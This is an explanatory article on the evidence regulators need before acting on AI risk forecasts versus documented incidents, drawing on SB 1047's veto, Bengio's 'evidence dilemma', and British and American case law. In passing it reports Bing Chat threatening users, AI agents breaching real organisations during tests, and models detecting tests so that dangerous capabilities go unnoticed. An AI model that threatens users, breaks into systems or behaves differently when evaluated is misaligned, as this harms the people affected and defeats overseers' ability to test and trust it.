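# Evidentiary standards for AI risk forecasts and documented incidents in regulation

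## The dispute over evidence in frontier AI regulation

Frontier AI regulation is the law governing the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the decisions officials make under it. Many of the harms it aims to prevent have never happened. An agency trying to prevent biological attacks by people using AI models has no such attack to study, so it has to rely on tests, expert judgment and forecasts. Other harms, such as fraud using imitated voices, have been documented. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about how good the evidence must be before a government acts, and especially about whether a forecast of harm should meet the same standard as a report of harm that has already occurred.

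*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. The underlying models are called foundation models. They take large amounts of data and computing power to produce, and companies then build many different applications on them. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples, but newer models have since far surpassed both. Because the models that count as frontier keep changing, a regulator who relies on last year's test results may have evidence about models that developers have already replaced.

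The evidence comes in several kinds. A documented incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm or a breach, and a near miss is a recorded event that could have caused harm but did not. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do now, under stated conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. No attack had occurred. The companies acted on what they could and could not establish about those models, and did not need to predict anything about later ones.

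A capability forecast is a claim about what models will be able to do by a future date, while a risk estimate is about how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave a very rough risk estimate in 2025. He put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

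### What regulators decide and how courts check it

Requiring information is the mildest demand a government can make of a developer. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws of roughly this type, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework describes how a developer plans to manage the severe risks of its models. Lawyers would call most of these duties process rules because they require a company to test, document or report but don't limit what it may build or release.

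Some proposals in the United States Congress in late 2026 would require continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, and some lawmakers want companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach, AP reports.

Other proposals would set conditions on a model's release. In late 2026 Amodei called for a law that, as Mathur describes it in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the model, and regulators could block its release, or even its internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. The federal government has already restricted access to models without such a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest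 models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the strictest measure, a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence.

A company that objects to an American agency's rule or order can usually ask a court to set it aside. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the most common test, judges ask whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its decision reasonably, rather than deciding for themselves how dangerous the model is. Some statutes instead require substantial evidence, meaning evidence a reasonable person could accept as adequate to support the agency's conclusion. European courts have their own tests, but in either system the agency needs evidence both to reach its decision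 and to leave a record that will survive a challenge. If officials impose a restriction quickly and then negotiate it away, a court may never review the evidence for it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the libertarian Cato Institute calls for the government to argue for any shutdown of a model before a judge, largely out of fear that a president would otherwise use the power against companies he dislikes.

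American courts do not ordinarily require a legislature to prove the facts behind an economic regulation, though they demand more when a statute burdens a constitutional right such as free speech. So when politicians argue over whether an AI bill has enough evidence behind it, they are mostly arguing about whether it is good policy. The legal standards for evidence take effect later, when an agency applies the statute.

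### Three parts of an evidentiary standard

An evidentiary standard sets how probable someone must show a claim to be, what quality of evidence is enough, and who has to produce it. People on all sides of the dispute speak of these three requirements as though they were a single bar to raise or lower.

The required probability is called the standard of proof. In most American civil trials it is "more likely than not", and in criminal trials it is much higher. Regulators and companies can act on much lower probabilities. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 did so because they could not rule out that their models would help someone build a weapon, though they had not concluded that this was probable. Draft laws often do not specify a probability. The Cato Institute praises the approach of a discussion draft from Anthropic that defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially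 to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition clearly sets how severe the harm must be, but not how likely. A regulator with the power to stop a model would need a figure for likelihood, or at least some way of deciding without one. Amodei's proposal, which uses "unacceptable" risk as its trigger, leaves the same gap.

A study that reports a higher probability of harm does not necessarily provide better evidence. Policymakers in medicine often prioritise randomised trials, but nobody can run one for a catastrophe, and the science of testing AI models is young. A regulator may have to choose among an incident report from the company involved, a laboratory test that outsiders have repeated, a simulation and a survey of experts. Bengio and colleagues write that some risks now have robust empirical evidence behind them, such as harms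 from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For others, especially those that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. A demand for "empirical" evidence would exclude some of that material, depending on what the speaker means by the word.

The burden of proof, or the duty to supply evidence, may fall on the regulator, who must then show danger, or on the developer, who must show safety. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described both designs among the systems that companies and governments were building. Some trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, while others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before it releases a model. The choice matters most when evidence is thin, because whoever carries the burden loses if neither side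 can prove its case. It also matters because developers hold much of the relevant information and have commercial reasons to withhold it.

A demand for "the same standard" for past and future harm can refer to the probability of the harm or to the quality of the evidence. Suppose a company announces, without releasing any logs, that its AI agent broke into a customer's network last month. A university team, with published data and methods, estimates a 5 percent chance that such agents will disable a hospital's systems within a year. Two commissioners at an agency both insist on the same standard, but they disagree about both claims. The first will act only on a harm that more likely than not has happened or will happen. She believes the company, so she accepts the break-in, but she sets aside the hospital estimate because 5 percent is below her threshold, whether or not the estimate is accurate.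 The second wants evidence that outsiders can check. He accepts the hospital estimate but asks for the company's logs before he will accept the break-in.

### The veto of SB 1047

The dispute became prominent in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to turn those models off, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

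In his veto message of 29 September, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) first criticised the bill for selecting models by their cost and the amount of computation used to build them. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not distinguish between systems used in high-risk settings and those performing only basic functions. His criticism is partly about evidence, because a model's size is a useful trigger for regulation only if it predicts danger. It leaves open whether catastrophic harm is a real prospect.

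In his veto message, Newsom wrote that any approach California took on its own "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before it acts. Later readers have tended to separate these statements, but together they rule out the simplest interpretation of the veto, that he would accept only harm that had already occurred as evidence. He objected that there was no "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and such an analysis is at least partly a forecast. But he also praised efforts to guard against "demonstrable risks" and pointed to the dozen or more bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. His complaint was about the quality of the evidence, but he left room for argument about what would satisfy him. He did not say how probable a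 catastrophe would have to be, or who would have to show it.

Other opponents of the bill relied more on the lack of documented harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had written to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both the letter and the veto as calls for "evidence-based AI policy". They describe a diverse coalition that wants to avoid highly committal policy without compelling evidence, and object that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically. The objection applies more to the Lofgren letter than to Newsom, who had asked for better analysis of where the technology was heading and had not made past casualties a condition for regulation.

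The phrase "high evidentiary standard" comes from *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors that Casper and colleagues also quote. Bommasani and his co-authors argued that risks should meet such a standard if policymakers pursue highly committal policy. This demand is narrower than the phrase alone suggests, and it leaves room for lighter measures based on weaker evidence.

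Wiener rejected any implication that his bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence. In a press release on the California State Senate website, he said that some of the leading minds in AI had crafted it and that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks were real and rapidly increasing. He was relying on expert judgment and on admissions by the regulated industry. A court would give some weight to both, but neither is a measurement, and much of the dispute between the two men is about whether such evidence is enough.

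Newsom announced at the same time that he would work with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models (quoted in Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). This led to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, in which Bommasani and colleagues counted prediction and modelling as evidence alongside observed harm.

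### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025, a few months after the veto, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described the same problem as an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. He was writing in the first full edition of an international scientific survey of the risks of advanced AI, which he chaired and which the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park had commissioned. Bengio attributed the dilemma to the pace and unpredictability of progress. If policymakers act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

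Work on the survey ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published the following month, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model. Bengio added a note explaining that the model had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He added that there was as yet no evidence about the model's real-world effects. The episode supports both sides of the dispute. It shows how quickly a policymaker who waits can fall behind, but also that well-informed people can misjudge the near future of their own field, which is a reason for caution about acting on anyone's forecast.

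In the second edition, of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues kept the dilemma but now emphasized that capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. In 2025 they had warned that acting too early could waste effort, and in 2026 they added that it could lead to harmful interventions or entrench ineffective ones. They also reported that testing had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

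Both versions depend on the assumption that evidence will arrive if policymakers wait for it. Casper and colleagues doubt this, citing Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing that Microsoft released in 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. Nobody was hurt, but other researchers lost most of what they could have learned. If companies can keep such lessons private, waiting alone will not give cautious regulators the evidence they want, and they may have to require reporting first.

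In 2026, AI agents (systems that can plan and act with little human oversight) breached real organisations during tests, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Some risks that had been supported by forecasts and laboratory work are now also supported by documented incidents. There is still no documented case of the gravest risks, such as a mass-casualty attack that depended on a frontier model or an AI system that people permanently lost the power to control.

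## Proving that something happened and proving that it might

In the example of the two commissioners, the company that reports a break-in by its AI agent is claiming that an event happened. Investigators may never learn whether it did, but more logs or another witness could settle the matter. The university team's 5 percent estimate for a hospital shutdown is a claim about how likely an event is, and the team itself thinks the shutdown probably won't happen.

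The probability of an unlikely event can be very well proven. Suppose a laboratory checks the balance of a die and throws it 6,000 times, and 1,000 of the throws are sixes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of a six is then about 15.7 to 17.6 percent. Hardly anyone would dispute that the chance is about one in six, although a six on the next throw is still unlikely. If a stranger produces a die and lets nobody examine it, one in six is still a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is much worse because he may have loaded the die.

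A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Throwing a four does not refute the claim that a six had one chance in six, and a year without a hospital shutdown would barely count against an estimate that the chance of one was 5 percent. Lord Bingham, a senior British judge, said in 2004, when discussing terrorism, that a judgment about what people will do is not shown to be wrong just because what was thought likely does not happen. The remark appears in the UK Supreme Court's *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). Repeated throws would test the claim about the die, but nobody can rerun a year, so anyone who estimates the risk of a rare AI harm has to rely on other evidence.

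### Chances in the law of damages

English and Australian courts worked out a version of this distinction long before AI, mainly when deciding how much to award injured people. In a civil trial, judges decide a disputed past event on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether it is more likely than not to have happened. Lord Simon of Glaisdale put this as odds of at least 51 to 49, in a 1974 judgment quoted in a speech on the UK Supreme Court website. The judge then disregards any remaining doubt. In a 2008 case, Lord Hoffmann described this as a binary system in which the only values are zero and one. If the party with the burden of proof persuades the judge that an event is 60 percent likely to have happened, the judge treats it as certain, whereas at 40 percent the judge treats it as though it never happened.

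The standard of proof is the same for every past event, but meeting it takes more evidence when the event is unlikely. In the House of Lords case *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001), Lord Hoffmann gave the example of an animal seen walking in Regent's Park. He would need stronger evidence to conclude that it was probably a lioness than that it was probably an Alsatian, because lionesses are much rarer there. Similarly, a regulator who asks only whether an event probably happened needs more evidence that a model copied itself out of a laboratory than that a chatbot gave someone bad legal advice.

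Judges treat future losses differently. In the 1970 House of Lords case *Mallett v McMonagle*, Lord Diplock explained that a court must estimate the chance of a future event and reflect it in the damages, whether the chance is more or less than even. If an injured person has a 30 percent chance of needing an operation that costs $50,000, the court adds $15,000 to the award. If it used the balance of probabilities, it would add nothing for a 49 percent chance and the full $50,000 for a 51 percent chance.

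Davies v Taylor (1974) concerned a woman whose husband had died in a road accident. She had left him five weeks earlier, so her loss depended on whether they would have got back together. Lord Reid refused to ask whether a reconciliation was more likely than not. He thought it almost absurd that a wife with a 40 percent chance should get nothing while a wife with a 60 percent chance got a reduced award. In his view, a court can find that a past event happened, but it can only evaluate the chance of a future one. The woman still lost because the prospect of a reconciliation was only speculative.

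The High Court of Australia took the same approach in 1990, in a case about a meatworker who had caught brucellosis at work and developed a psychiatric illness. He might have become ill anyway because of a bad back. The court held that a judge should adjust damages according to how probable such an event was, according to the law firm summary *Malec v JC Hutton Pty Ltd* (1990), by Legal Helpdesk Lawyers. Three of the judges suggested ignoring only chances below about 1 percent and treating those above 99 percent as practically certain. Earlier Australian cases, as the law firm Cooper Grace Ward (2016) describes them, required a defendant to show with reasonable precision how an injured person's existing condition would have developed. Under Malec, the defendant need only establish how probable that development was.

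The division between past and future is not always clear. *McGregor on Damages* (McGregor, 2009) also distinguishes causing a loss from measuring one, and applies the balance of probabilities to causation. That rule decided Gregg v Scott (2005), brought by a patient whose doctor had been slow to recognise his cancer. By three to two, the House of Lords required him to show that he had started with a better than 50 percent chance of survival, according to a summary by the law firm CMS. His survival lay in the future, but whether the delay had caused him a loss was a question of causation. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that everything has a determinate cause, even when we do not know what it is. Similarly, whether a fully trained AI model can do something dangerous under given conditions is a question about the present, even if nobody has yet run the test that would answer it.

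When a claim is for money, a judge can account for a low probability by awarding part of the sum, such as 30 percent. A regulator cannot divide the decision to release an AI model in this way. It can respond to a modest risk with a modest measure, such as a reporting duty, but at some point it must either allow the release or stop it. Courts face the same all-or-nothing choice when they decide whether to take a child from its family.

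### When the facts behind a prediction are in doubt

In England and Wales, a court may make a care order only if a child "is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm" through inadequate care or being beyond parental control. The House of Lords considered this test in *In re H. (Minors)* (1996). A girl had accused her mother's partner of sexual abuse, and the local authority wanted care orders for her three younger sisters. The trial judge thought there was a real possibility that the girl was telling the truth but did not find the abuse proven.

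The law lords held that "likely" meant a real possibility that nobody could sensibly ignore given the nature and gravity of the harm, and that the harm need not be more likely than not. The Supreme Court later explained in Re S-B (2009) that a lower likelihood justifies immediate action if the fear is that a child will be killed than if the fear is that the child will miss school.

The House of Lords, however, refused the orders by three to two. A court could act on a real possibility of harm only "on the basis of facts and not suspicion", according to The Independent's *Care order for child at risk must be based on facts* (1996). Lord Nicholls, for the majority, wanted to protect parents from losing a child on suspicion alone. If a judge could infer a real possibility of future abuse from a real possibility of past abuse, the accused parent would in effect have to prove that nothing had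 happened. The authority could also use an allegation it had failed to prove as present harm to establish future harm, so the requirement to prove present harm would have no effect.

The UK Supreme Court's *Re J* (2013) applied the rule to harder facts. A three-week-old baby had died with multiple rib fractures, and an earlier court had found that one of her parents caused the injuries but could not say which. Years later the mother was living with a new husband and three other children. The local authority chose to rely only on the possibility that she had hurt the baby. All seven justices dismissed its appeal. Baroness Hale said that a real possibility that something has happened is not enough to predict that it will happen again. Reasonable suspicion could justify an investigation, and even interim protection, but not the long-term removal of a child.

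In *Re J* the court did not require proof that the mother had harmed anyone before. Baroness Hale listed many other facts that might support a prediction, such as whether a parent had delayed getting medical help or deceived the authorities. The earlier court had found that this mother colluded to hide what happened and kept the baby away from health professionals, but the local authority had decided not to use those findings.

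Lord Browne-Wilkinson had dissented in *In re H*, using the example of air-raid officials in 1940 who receive five unconfirmed sightings of aircraft that might be enemy bombers. Each sighting is probably not genuine, but together they create a real possibility of a raid, so the officials would be right to sound the alarm. He also thought that the five unproven sightings could not add up to proof that bombers were approaching, which goes too far. If each has a 20 percent chance of being genuine and they are independent, the chance that at least one is genuine is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If all five observers saw the same British squadron coming home, the reports together are worth little more than one. In either case, an official who ignored every unproven sighting would lose useful evidence.

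In *Rehman*, the House of Lords took an approach much closer to that dissent. The Home Secretary wanted to deport a Pakistani minister of religion because of alleged links to an Islamist terrorist organisation. A special tribunal tested each allegation against "a high civil balance of probabilities", found that none met it, and allowed his appeal. The law lords held that this was the wrong way to judge the case. Lord Hoffmann said that a standard of proof makes sense when the question is whether an event happened, but here the question was the extent of future risk. Whether that risk justified deportation depended on the probability of harm, the importance of the security interest and the consequences for the man himself. The Home Secretary's opinion still needed a factual basis established by evidence, and a tribunal could reject an opinion that no reasonable Home Secretary could hold. Lord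 Slynn thought fairness required the government to prove specific past acts to the ordinary civil standard.

In *U3* the UK Supreme Court confirmed that Lord Hoffmann's approach had prevailed. The government had taken British citizenship from a woman who had lived in territory held by the Islamic State group in Syria. She admitted going to Syria, but the court considered what would follow if she had denied it. Even if a tribunal thought it more likely than not that she had never been there, the government's decision could still be rational, given how much harm she might do if she was a terrorist. But the government could not rely on the allegation at all if there was no real possibility that she had been there.

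Under both *Re J* and *Rehman*, a real possibility of future harm can be enough to justify action. In *Re J*, the prediction must be based on facts proven on the balance of probabilities, whereas in *Rehman* it can also draw on past events that may have happened but have not been proven. Suppose an AI regulator receives several plausible but unconfirmed reports of an agent deleting customers' backups. Under the rule in *Re J*, it could investigate but could not impose a long-term restriction based on those reports alone. Under *Rehman*, it could include them in its overall assessment.

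Much of the difference comes from the Children Act, which the judges read as deliberately protecting parents from intervention based on suspicion. Some of it comes from who decides. In care cases the court itself decides, while in deportation cases a tribunal reviews the judgment of a minister who has expert advice and answers to Parliament. But the Parole Board also makes its own decisions about releasing prisoners, and the Supreme Court held in 2023 that the Board can weigh allegations of past behaviour without each one being proved. The severity of the measure does not explain the difference, since losing one's citizenship is also severe.

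The gap may also be closing. Most of the justices in *Re J* thought that the fact that a parent was one of the possible culprits could count alongside other facts, though Lord Wilson objected that a fact with no weight on its own gains none when combined with others. In the same case, Lord Reed expressed some sympathy for the dissent in *In re H*. Twelve years later he wrote the judgment in *U3*, where he called the air-raid example "apt".

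These cases are about orders against individuals, so they are only analogies for industry-wide rules. But they suggest that it is useful to ask how much of any AI forecast consists of facts that someone could prove now.

### The layers of an AI risk forecast

An estimate of a 5 percent chance that AI agents will disable a hospital's systems within a year contains several claims, and the evidence for each is different.

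| Layer | What the team can prove now | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | An agent completed six of ten break-in exercises under stated conditions | How it would perform against a real hospital |
| Trend | Last year's agent completed two of the same ten exercises | How next year's agent will perform |
| Route to harm | Some hospitals run software with known weaknesses | Whether attackers will get the agent, break in and cause a shutdown |
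| Probability | The calculation follows from the inputs | Whether the inputs are right |
| Severity | How long past cyberattacks closed hospital departments | How much harm this attack would do |

Measured capability is the layer most like an ordinary finding of fact, because the team can publish its logs and others can repeat the exercises. The older results in a trend are also facts, but extending the trend beyond the last test is an inference. The route to harm usually mixes fact and inference, since someone can inspect a hospital's software today but has to predict what criminals will choose to do next spring. The probability and severity of an attack that has not happened are inferences, even when the team bases them on good records.

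The team might reach its 5 percent by multiplying three estimates: a 50 percent chance that attackers get hold of a capable agent, a 40 percent chance that they break into a hospital if they have the agent, and a 25 percent chance that, once they break in, they shut down its systems before staff can contain the attack (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05). If the true chance of breaking in is 80 percent, the result doubles to 10 percent. Repeating the laboratory exercises a hundred times might improve the estimate for breaking in, but it wouldn't measure how quickly hospital staff respond.

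Treating each step as a fact to be proven on the balance of probabilities can lead to bad mistakes. If each of the three steps had a 60 percent chance, an official who rounded every step up to certainty would conclude that the attack will happen, although the chance of all three would be only about 22 percent. With the team's original numbers, none of the steps is more likely than not, so the same official would round each down to zero and conclude that there was no risk. The binary method works for deciding whether an event occurred, but a risk cannot be calculated by applying it to each step.

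The rule in *Re J* fits measured results fairly well. A regulator could require developers and researchers to prove their test results, then evaluate the inferences drawn from them without requiring each to be more likely than not. It could not use the rule to dismiss a forecast merely because no hospital has yet been attacked in this way.

### From an incident to a rule

For some purposes, a proven incident avoids these problems. A court deciding whether a company must pay for a break-in last month does not need to know whether there will be another. Baroness Hale pointed out in *Re J* that civil law compensates for past harm and does not try to predict whether future harm is likely.

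A rule applies to what companies do next. If an agency requires every developer to limit its agents' access to the internet because one agent broke into a network, it is predicting that similar break-ins will otherwise recur and that the limit will prevent some of them. These predictions may be easy to support, for example when the same model is still on sale with the same permissions. If the developer has withdrawn the model and fixed the fault, the agency has to argue that other models have the same fault or that the fault may return.

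Baroness Hale asked whether what happened years earlier to a tiny baby, in very different circumstances, could predict harm to much older children in a new household. An agency likewise needs to ask whether an AI incident could predict future harm, which depends partly on whether the model, its safeguards and its users have changed.

An incident proves that at least one route to harm works, whereas a forecast can only argue that one does. In the hospital example, the team would no longer have to infer that an agent can get from a first intrusion to a shutdown. But a single incident does not establish how often this will happen. The rate could be one shutdown in a hundred attempts or one in a million, and those rates call for very different rules.

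### Four hard cases

In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance of the same kind that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses are hazards, but so are dangerous circumstances in which no one has yet come close to harm. Someone who records a hazard therefore reports a fact and makes a prediction. The definition does not say how likely harm must be to count as plausible.

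AI agents under test have already broken into real organisations. A regulator can establish what happened from the logs of the company running the test and the company breached. If the agent damaged files or violated protected rights, the event is an incident under the OECD's definition. If it caused none of the harms the definition lists, the event may be only a hazard, although a regulator that counts every breach as an incident would record it as one. Predicting future break-ins is harder. If engineers had forgotten to disconnect the test from the internet, the break-in proves that the agent can break in, but it is weaker evidence of how agents behave when customers use them for ordinary work.

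A simulated attack in a laboratory is not an incident, because it harms no one outside. Researchers can still prove that it happened, for example by showing that a model attacked a fictional company in 30 of 100 trials. The simulation is not a hazard either, since it could not have hurt anyone, but a publicly available model with a tendency to attack is a hazard, because it plausibly could. To prove such a tendency from the simulation, researchers must infer that the model would behave similarly outside the laboratory. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported, and this weakens the inference in both directions. A model may behave better when it detects a test, or it may attack because it has worked out that the target is fictional.

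A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is describing its own evidence. Outsiders can check the statement by comparing the test results with the capability limit the developer set. The statement does not establish that the model has the capability or give a probability that it does. It is also not a forecast, because it concerns what the model can do now. The developer is in a similar position to the judge in *In re H*, who could neither rule out the abuse nor find it proven. Under the rule in *Re J*, such a doubt could not support a lasting restriction on its own. Under *Rehman*, it could carry some weight, and more if the feared harm was catastrophic. The analogy is imperfect because a court often cannot learn more about what happened inside a family years ago, whereas a developer can usually run another test. A regulator might reasonably treat the doubt as grounds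 for ordering one.

A trend line is the purest forecast of the four, although it consists of measurements up to the last data point. Two analysts can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the future. Suppose one fits a line to the last two years and finds that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, while the other uses a longer period and gets seven months. The first line implies a 64-fold increase over the next two years, and the second about 11-fold. Anyone can verify the measurements and the arithmetic, but choosing between the lines requires a judgment about which period better represents the future. The extended line describes models that do not exist yet, so it fits neither of the OECD's categories, and a regulator that collected only reports of incidents and hazards would have no record of it.

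## How American courts review official predictions

Suppose an agency has to choose between the four-month and seven-month trend lines, and bases a rule for AI agents on the steeper one. If a developer challenges the rule under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the judges will usually defer more to that choice than to the agency's findings about how last year's agents performed in a test, and they will not try to decide which line is right.

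Most of the law on reviewing official predictions comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The Act doesn't cover state agencies. Those agencies, including any that enforce the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, are subject to their own states' administrative law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from ordinary review. If the Commerce Department relied on that Act when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could have challenged the order on constitutional grounds, but probably not for being poorly reasoned.

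### How a court works through a challenge

An agency might adopt the university team's 5 percent estimate for a hospital shutdown and require developers to stop their agents from probing outside networks without permission. Before issuing such a rule, the agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones. The proposal, comments, studies and the agency's final explanation make up the record, and the court reviews the rule on that record instead of hearing witnesses.

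Judges decide for themselves whether Congress gave an agency the power to make a rule, because that depends on what a statute means. Congress may also have required the agency to find a certain level of risk before it acts. In the Benzene case of 1980, a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that Congress had done so for workplace chemicals.

The judges then review the agency's reasons, usually under the test stated in the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to attribute to expertise. Judges consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its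 lawyers cannot offer better ones in court.

Judges review a finding of fact by comparing it with the evidence in the record. Suppose the agency found that an AI agent completed six of ten break-in exercises. If the logs show only four, the finding contradicts the evidence, and the court may set aside the rule. If two laboratories got different results, the agency may accept either one as long as it explains why. Where a statute requires substantial evidence instead, the review is often much the same in practice. Under either test, judges can uphold a finding that they would not have made themselves.

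Judges cannot check a prediction directly against the record, because the predicted event has not happened yet. They can still review the underlying facts in the ordinary way, then examine how the agency reasoned from those facts to its conclusion. If the agency estimated a 25 percent chance that an intruder would shut down a hospital before staff could respond, the judges might ask where that number came from, whether the agency acknowledged its uncertainty, and whether it answered a commenter who argued that hospitals usually contain such attacks. If the answers are reasonable, the judges can uphold the rule even if they would have estimated 1 percent.

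When an agency's explanation is inadequate, the court normally sends the matter back and often cancels the rule in the meantime. The agency can adopt the same rule again with better reasons, so losing in court does not mean that its forecast was false.

### Predictions on an inconclusive record

In 1975 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, barred the owners of daily newspapers from acquiring stations in the same community. It wanted local audiences to hear a wider range of views. Nearly 200 parties commented, and some submitted studies of how newspaper ownership affected competition and programming. The Commission found the studies inconclusive and saw no pattern of abuse by existing owners. It adopted the ban anyway, because it thought even a small gain in diversity was worth pursuing.

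The Commission was much more cautious about owners who already had both a newspaper and a station. Making them sell would also have increased diversity, but the Commission predicted that forced sales would disrupt service and transfer many stations to out-of-town owners. It ordered sales in only 16 cases, where one owner had something close to a local monopoly.

In *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld all of the Commission's rules on owning both a newspaper and a broadcast station, which publishers and broadcasters considered too strict and a citizens' group and the Justice Department considered too weak. The Court accepted the ban on new combinations because diversity of viewpoints is hard to measure and evidence of specific abuses is hard to collect, so the Commission could rely on its experience. That experience suggested that a newspaper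 and a station with the same owner were unlikely to disagree as much as competitors would.

The appeals court had also complained that the record did not show how much forced sales would harm service. The Supreme Court replied that the questions were mostly predictive, such as whether new owners would perform as well as the old ones or have enough money for local programmes. For judgments like these, it said, "complete factual support in the record" was neither possible nor required. Here the remark protected the Commission's decision to leave most owners alone, though it sounds like support for regulating on thin evidence. The Commission also had some evidence that forced sales could harm service. Its own study had found that newspaper-owned television stations gave slightly more of their time to several kinds of local programming.

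An AI regulator could cite this case if the harm it feared was hard to measure. But the FCC was predicting how owners would behave in an industry it had licensed for four decades. A new AI agency would not have that experience, so judges might reasonably give its intuitions less weight.

### Forecasts that little harm will follow

In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew up a table of the environmental effects of producing a typical reactor's fuel and disposing of its waste. It entered zero for the long-term storage of the most dangerous waste. It assumed that the country would bury this waste in a bed of salt several hundred metres underground, and that nothing would escape after the site closed. The boards that licensed individual power plants had to use this figure and could not consider whether it was wrong.

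The Commission admitted that the assumption was uncertain. A geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging might let water into the site, and the water might carry radioactive material out. Nobody had yet chosen a site, and the Commission called the evidence that it would find a suitable one "tentative but favorable". But its staff had modelled how contaminated water would flow if the storage failed, and concluded that the consequences would be small in all but the most improbable cases.

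The State of New York and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the rule because under it the chance of a leak could never affect a decision to license a plant. They did not seriously dispute that the waste would probably stay where it was. An appeals court accepted their objection, but all eight Supreme Court justices who took part in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) voted to reverse.

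Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave three reasons. First, the Commission had made the zero-release assumption for a limited purpose, and separate programmes would choose the site and the technology. Second, the assumption was one line in a table that deliberately overstated other releases, for example by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the site closed. Third, the Commission was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science". She wrote that a court examining this kind of determination, "as opposed to simple findings of fact", must generally be at its most deferential.

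AI regulators are most likely to quote the last reason, but the Court relied on the other two as well. It also emphasized that the Commission had disclosed the uncertainties. The Court might have rejected the figure of zero if the Commission had concealed them or had used the figure to decide where to bury the waste. The justices decided only that the Commission's reasoning was acceptable when it made the forecast. More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent repository for the spent fuel from its commercial reactors.

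The FCC later received similar deference when it repealed the newspaper rule that the Court had upheld in 1978. In 2016, it had concluded that this rule and two other limits on media ownership were still necessary. In 2017, under a new chair, it decided that cable television and the internet had made them obsolete. It repealed two of the rules, loosened the third, and predicted that the changes were unlikely to harm ownership by women and minorities.

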